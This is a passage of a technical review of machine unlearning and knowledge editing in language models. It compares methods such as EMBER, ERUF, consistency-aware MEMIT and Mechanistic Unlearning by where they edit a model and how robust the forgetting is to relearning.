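In the Enron experiments, Chen and colleagues tried to predict which untargeted details a model would forget. Their best predictor was the dot product between the gradient for a detail and the average gradient for the targeted ones. After gradient ascent, its correlation with forgetting was 0.73. The correlation was 0.36 for the similarity of hidden states, and there was almost no correlation for closeness in the network of who emailed whom.

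The strong correlation is less surprising than it may seem. For a small training step of size η, basic calculus gives

change in log p ≈ −η (g · ḡ)

where p is the probability of an untargeted detail, g is the gradient of log p, and ḡ is the average of the same gradient for the targeted details. Details with similar gradients should therefore become less likely together. The result shows that the details share weights, but it doesn't identify the representations behind the overlap or show that making them more separate would help.

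Wybitul and colleagues went beyond these correlations with a controlled test. They held the data and unlearning algorithms fixed and compared models whose representations were entangled to different degrees. Unlearning did less collateral damage in the less entangled models, which is good evidence that entanglement contributes to the damage. The test is less informative about why forgotten answers return.

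### Separating the explanations

An experiment would have to vary entanglement, output-only training and distributed assembly independently to separate their effects. Invented people would make this easier, because researchers could train a control model on everything except the facts to be forgotten. They could also give some people single-token names and others multi-token names, with both kinds equally frequent in the training text.

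Researchers could vary entanglement by stating the facts to forget either in separate passages or mixed with facts to keep, then checking that the representations differ. They could vary the objective by training on outputs alone or by also requiring the hidden states at the name to match those of the control model. Both versions should be able to change the same weights, and training should stop when the models do equally badly on direct questions. The table gives the main result each explanation predicts.

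| Change to the experiment | Joining of tokens | Output-only training | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token names | Fewer facts return | Little difference | Little difference |
| Separate passages | Little difference | Little difference | Less damage to other facts |
| Target for hidden states | Facts still return by other routes | Far fewer facts return | Damage still depends on overlap |

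The researchers would need to test unusual token splits as well as relearning, and compare every result with the control model.

To test the role of layers as well, researchers would have to find a path through the layers that unlearning left intact, block it, and see whether brief retraining still restores the answer. Blocking an unrelated path of the same size would show whether any difference comes from general damage to the model.

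## Methods aimed at the entity itself as tests of the explanation

If edits and unlearning fail because they leave parts of entity assembly unchanged, changing those parts should make the old knowledge harder to recover. Several methods now do this by altering the embeddings of distinctive tokens, the vector at the last token of a name, or the layers that retrieve facts about an entity. Better results support the explanation only if they are due to where the model was changed. A new method usually also differs from older ones in its objective, its data or the size of its update, any of which could account for the improvement.

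### Erasing a concept from the token embeddings

EMBER, a method from Suslik and colleagues (June 2026), intervenes at the start of the process by editing token embeddings. A second method, such as RMU, edits the layers. To erase Harry Potter, EMBER uses 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages related to Harry Potter and 300 from unrelated pages.

EMBER first puts the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences into the columns of a matrix E and factors it:

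E ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a direction that several embeddings share. Y records how much of each feature each token contains. For every feature, the algorithm keeps the largest 1 percent of the entries in Y and sets the rest to zero, so each feature belongs to a small group of tokens.

The second step selects features tied to the concept. It compares tokens that occur only in the Harry Potter sentences with tokens that occur only in the unrelated ones:

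ρ = (average size of Y for concept tokens) / (average size of Y for unrelated tokens)

If ρ is above 2, a language model describes what the feature's tokens have in common without being told the target concept. A second prompt is then used to check whether the description fits Harry Potter. On average, 1.7 features per concept passed both checks in Gemma-2-2B and 2.6 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The last step subtracts the selected features from the embedding e of each concept token that contains them:

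e ← e − δ Σ yᵢzᵢ

With δ = 1, this removes exactly the amount the factorization found. Larger values, which push the embedding's component along the feature past zero, often worked better. The edit changed at most 174 tokens, or 0.14 percent of Llama's vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts, including golf, cannabis and World War II. The table shows Llama's average percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concept, before and after brief retraining on related paragraphs. The unedited model scored 84.4%, and guessing would give 25%. CRISP and SNMF are two other methods that work on MLP layers.

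| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 |

The 35 percent figure comes from the full method, which combines EMBER with the researchers' own way of removing features from MLPs, so comparing it with 70 to 76 percent for the earlier methods mixes the effects of two changes. Comparing RMU with and without EMBER gives a fairer estimate of what the embeddings contribute. Accuracy just after erasure was almost the same in both cases, but relearning restored 23 points less with EMBER. However, the researchers tuned each combination separately, so RMU may have run with different settings in the two cases.

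Two controls edited the same tokens in other ways. One replaced each embedding with the average over the whole vocabulary, and the other added random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edit. With the layers unchanged, EMBER lowered Llama's accuracy to 45.8 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for the average embedding and 76.9 percent for noise. This shows that the direction of the edit matters, but not whether its location does, because all three methods edit the embeddings. A test of location would hold the direction fixed and change where the edit is made, for instance by making an equally large edit in another layer. The comparison also covers accuracy only just after erasure, not after relearning.

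Using the average embedding removes everything that distinguishes the edited tokens from one another, including whatever EMBER subtracts, but surprisingly it damages the model's answers less than EMBER does. EMBER's advantage therefore can't come only from removing information. When δ is above 1, the edited embeddings may also give the later layers misleading information.

EMBER shows that embeddings are worth editing, and any route that starts from an edited token has to use the changed embedding. This fits the claim that other methods leave a usable route to the knowledge. But it provides little evidence about how a model joins the pieces of a name, because many of the edited tokens, such as "Hogwarts", identify the concept on their own, and several of the concepts are ordinary words. After the full method erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still described Prince Harry correctly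 but responded to a question about the main character in Harry Potter with a request for context. This suggests that an edit can affect one use of a token while sparing another, though it is a single example and the method also changed the MLPs.

Splitting the same words into different tokens would be a more direct test, because the new tokens would have unedited embeddings. Suslik and colleagues expect a similar gap between languages, since editing English tokens would not suppress a concept that the model reaches through another language's tokens.

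### Making a known name look unknown

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) intervenes at the last token of the name, where the model has usually combined the pieces. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features respond mainly to names the model learned in training, and others mainly to names that were not in its training data.

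To find them, the researchers gave each feature a score:

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

Features above 0.4 count as signs of a known name and those below −0.4 as signs of an unknown one. Unlearning then minimizes

Σ max(z + 1, 0) over known features + Σ max(1 − z, 0) over unknown features

where z is the feature's value before the autoencoder applies its threshold. The loss reaches zero once every known feature is at −1 or below and every unknown feature is at 1 or above. Unlike gradient ascent, training then has no reason to continue. Each step uses only the name, without a sentence around it, and applies the loss at one randomly chosen layer.

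On questions about 100 real people, the method lowered accuracy from 81.1 to 46.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 80.1 to 57.1 percent in Gemma-2-9B, with little damage to knowledge about other people. These were the best results in the comparison, but the models still answered about half the questions correctly. On adversarial prompts, Llama scored 56.3 percent.

The researchers also applied older methods to passages about the person, to the full name, and to the name's last token alone. This comes closer to testing whether it matters where a method is applied. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent, so lower is better.

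| Method and model | Passages | Full name | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Llama | 69.1 | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent, Gemma | 75.3 | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| NPO, Llama | 69.3 | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| NPO, Gemma | 73.9 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
| RMU, Llama | 79.2 | 74.4 | 56.9 |
| RMU, Gemma | 74.2 | 73.9 | 75.1 |

Moving to the last token helped a lot for RMU on Llama and by less than four points for gradient ascent. In the other three cases it made no difference or made forgetting worse. The move also changes the training text, and for gradient ascent and NPO it changes the task too, because a loss on the name teaches the model not to write the name. RMU gives the cleanest comparison because it acts on internal vectors, but the move helped it only on Llama. In Gemma, RMU at the last token left accuracy at 75.1 percent, while the recognition features lowered it to 57.1 percent at the same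 token. That difference must come from the objective or the choice of layers.

Measurements inside the model more clearly support the idea that output-only training leaves entity knowledge in place. Yamashita and colleagues trained Llama until it gave no correct answers about a person, or as few as training could achieve. They then measured the attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues use to gauge how many related words the vector at the end of the name promotes. Gradient ascent left the rate virtually unchanged, even when applied to the name itself. Their own method lowered it substantially, especially in the middle and later layers. Gradient ascent could change any of these layers, so its failure to lower the rate suggests a problem with the objective more than a restriction on where the method could act.

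### Questions that leave out the usual name

A method that removes the entity itself should also affect questions that use an alias or a description. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* tests this with a method called ERUF. It begins with a person's activation signature, a direction in the MLP activations:

d = average over prompts about the person − average over other prompts

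The averages use standardized activations, and most of the other prompts concern different people, so the signature direction should not just represent people in general. While the model runs, a small added module splits each hidden state into a part along this direction and a remainder, and weakens the first part when it is unusually large. Further training then teaches the model to behave this way without the module.

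The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3.1-8B still answered questions with information about the people it was meant to forget. SimNPO is one of the comparison methods.

| Type of question | Before | SimNPO | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1 | 84.9 | 12.9 |
| Alias only | 88.9 | 87.9 | 22.5 |
| Description only | 69.7 | 85.9 | 21.3 |
| Name masked | 40.0 | 38.2 | 21.7 |
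| Other languages | 84.5 | 93.8 | 32.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 69.7 | 70.9 | 34.1 |

SimNPO failed on direct requests too, so its high score for aliases isn't evidence of a special weakness there. ERUF's results are more informative. After ERUF, the recovery rate was 17 percent of its original value for direct requests, 25 percent for aliases, 31 percent for descriptions and 54 percent for masked names. Forgetting therefore weakens as the usual name disappears, as we would expect if the model can still identify the person in some ways that the change doesn't affect. But the rate was also 49 percent when the model was pressed to answer, even though pressure does not in itself change the tokens of a name.

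ERUF's success can't be credited to the signature alone, because the training objective also penalizes the original answers and the tokens of the person's name. The paper measures hidden knowledge with a ratio that compares the probability of words linked to the person before and after unlearning. Removing either penalty undid much of the effect on this ratio, which was 0.066 with the full objective, 1.275 without the penalty on name tokens, and 1.098 without the penalty on original answers. The ablation does not include a version with both penalties but no signature.

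The paper treats this ratio as a sign of internal activation, but it is calculated from the model's output probabilities over the first ten tokens, so it favors a method that directly lowers the probability of name tokens. The hidden states give some independent support, since they changed 5.9 times as much on prompts about forgotten people as on harmless prompts.

The effect also varied between models and tests. A 3-billion-parameter Llama and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen rarely wrote the forgotten names, yet the ratio rose to 3.06 and 11.03, respectively. On an independent benchmark with four singers, the score for ordinary questions fell from 0.742 to 0.362, but the score for filling in blanks fell only from 0.788 to 0.601. ERUF also suppressed some knowledge of musicians the model was meant to remember.

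### Many prompts about one person

An edit can fail on an alias because it was computed from too few prompts, even if it acts in the right place. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) adapts MEMIT to this problem. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues collect facts about a person from Wikidata, turn them into prompts, add paraphrases, and select the prompts whose keys best cover the variation among them. About 70 prompts are enough for one person.

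For each prompt j, the method finds a change δⱼ to the hidden state h that makes the model answer that it doesn't know. A penalty keeps the resulting states close together:

λ ‖(hⱼ + δⱼ) − average of the earlier edited states‖²

MEMIT's formula then writes all the changes into the MLPs. The aim is to keep the edits for a person's birthplace, films and nicknames from conflicting.

In Llama-3-8B, the recall score for the targeted people fell from 79.6 to 26.6 with MEMIT and to 15.9 with the new method. The score for closely related facts that the model should keep fell from 90.7 to 76.4 with MEMIT and to 72.2 with the new method, so the extra forgetting caused some extra damage. The next table gives separate scores, from 0 to 100, for three kinds of question about the targeted people.

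| Model and question | Before | MEMIT | Consistent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, simple | 71.8 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3, synonyms | 59.0 | 24.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3, other languages | 45.6 | 36.1 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1, simple | 72.5 | 16.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1, synonyms | 85.6 | 39.4 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1, other languages | 56.7 | 34.3 | 21.4 |

After MEMIT, both models retained far more knowledge when tested with synonyms than with simple questions, as expected from the method's dependence on the key. The new method removed this gap in Llama 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that it does worse when a question doesn't mention the name. Knowledge remained hardest to suppress when the questions were translated.

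Like MEMIT, the new method takes its keys at the last subject token and changes MLP weights. Its improved forgetting must therefore come from the objective or from the number and choice of prompts, rather than from editing a neglected part of name assembly. The consistency penalty's contribution is unclear because the researchers varied its weight only between 0.01 and 0.2, with little effect, and did not report a run without the penalty.

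They did make one comparison in which only the place was meant to change. For ten people, they applied the same method at the last subject token and then at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3, the remaining recall was 12.9 at the subject and 14.2 at the end of the prompt, and the scores for related facts were 53.5 and 51.4. The differences were similar in Llama 3.1. Applying the method at the subject worked slightly better on both measures, but the differences are much smaller than the loss of more than 30 points that Deng and colleagues found when they moved ROME to the end of the question. Training on many varied prompts may make the exact position less important. The two studies also used different tasks, and it is probably easier to make a model say it doesn't know than to make it give a particular new answer.

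### Fact lookup or extraction

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the most thorough test of whether it matters where in the model a method makes its changes. It distinguishes the early MLPs that look up facts about a subject from the later components that extract the requested fact. If a method changes only the later components, the fact remains in the subject's vector, and a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

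They tested three larger models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, on the athletes from the Google DeepMind study. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states and chose the layers over which accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. They then trained only the MLPs in those layers and, for comparison, only the components that causal tracing or a faster approximation, attribution patching, rated as most important to the output. Each group had the same number of trainable weights and was trained with the same loss.

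One task was to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows percent accuracy on the original prompt, on multiple-choice questions about the same players, and on a test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
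| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole network | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Edits guided by attribution patching and edits to the lookup layers work equally well on the original prompt, but their results differ greatly on multiple-choice questions. In a second task, the researchers gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat edits made anywhere else by more than 40 percentage points. Probes recovered the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, but much less often after edits to the lookup layers.

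Retraining on half of the edited athletes restored up to 63 percent of the old answers for the other half when causal tracing had guided the edits, compared with about 20 percent when the edits targeted the lookup layers. However, edits to the whole network or to randomly chosen components limited relearning nearly as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit than for lookup layers as the only good target. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned more than 7 percent of the old answers, so the test could not distinguish the methods.

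Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the weight of the editing loss separately for each group of components, so the groups differed in more than which components were edited. When they edited 64 athletes in Llama, for example, the learning rate was 2.5 times higher for the lookup layers than for the whole network. They chose these settings without looking at the robustness tests, which makes the comparison fairer, but some of the difference could still reflect larger updates. In a separate experiment, they switched off weights instead of training them. Lookup layers again did better on multiple-choice questions when the number of weights switched off was the same, so the size of the edit is unlikely to explain the whole result.

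These experiments support the idea that depth contributes to the failures. They don't test the joining of tokens, because the DeepMind team found that attention mostly joins the parts of an athlete's name before layer 2. Guo and colleagues found later attention heads that affect the representation of the sport, but left them out because those heads might be joining tokens or doing something else.

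Changing only the lookup MLPs worked, so redundancy can play only a limited role, at least for this kind of fact. If other layers held strong backup routes to an athlete's sport, the model should still have answered many multiple-choice questions correctly after the change. Changing more layers and components worked less well than choosing the right ones. Similarly, KUDA did better when it changed four MLP layers than when it also changed attention.

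### Knowledge in a known location

Later work questions whether locating knowledge helps at all. Hase and colleagues had raised such doubts about editing, and *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) extended them to unlearning. According to *LACUNA* (2026), the 2025 paper found that successful unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the weights that localization methods select.

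This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, but a localization method can fail either because location doesn't matter or because the method picks the wrong weights. In an ordinary model, researchers can't tell which has happened, because nobody knows where the knowledge is. *LACUNA* points out that checking one attribution method against another doesn't help, since agreement between them wouldn't show that either is right.

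*LACUNA* avoids the problem by choosing, before the model sees the data, which weights will store certain knowledge. It can then measure how precisely an unlearning method targets those weights. Existing methods proved imprecise, but a simple gradient-based method gave robust unlearning when directed at the correct weights. This suggests that location does matter and that current methods are bad at finding it.

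However, the location of knowledge is unusually simple in this testbed. If training confines a fact to chosen weights, changing those weights should be enough. In an ordinary model, Hochman and colleagues found that the same fact can often be recalled through different sets of layers. The testbed result therefore shows what precise targeting can achieve when knowledge has a definite location, which knowledge of a real person may not have.

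Wybitul and colleagues used a related training technique to vary entanglement in six small models. For part of the training, articles about biology could update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Unlearning biology from the least entangled models did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge with two methods, and about three quarters as much with a third. But the technique concentrates biology in a few weights as well as separating it from other topics, so some of the benefit could come from where biology is stored, even though the unlearning methods had no information about its location.
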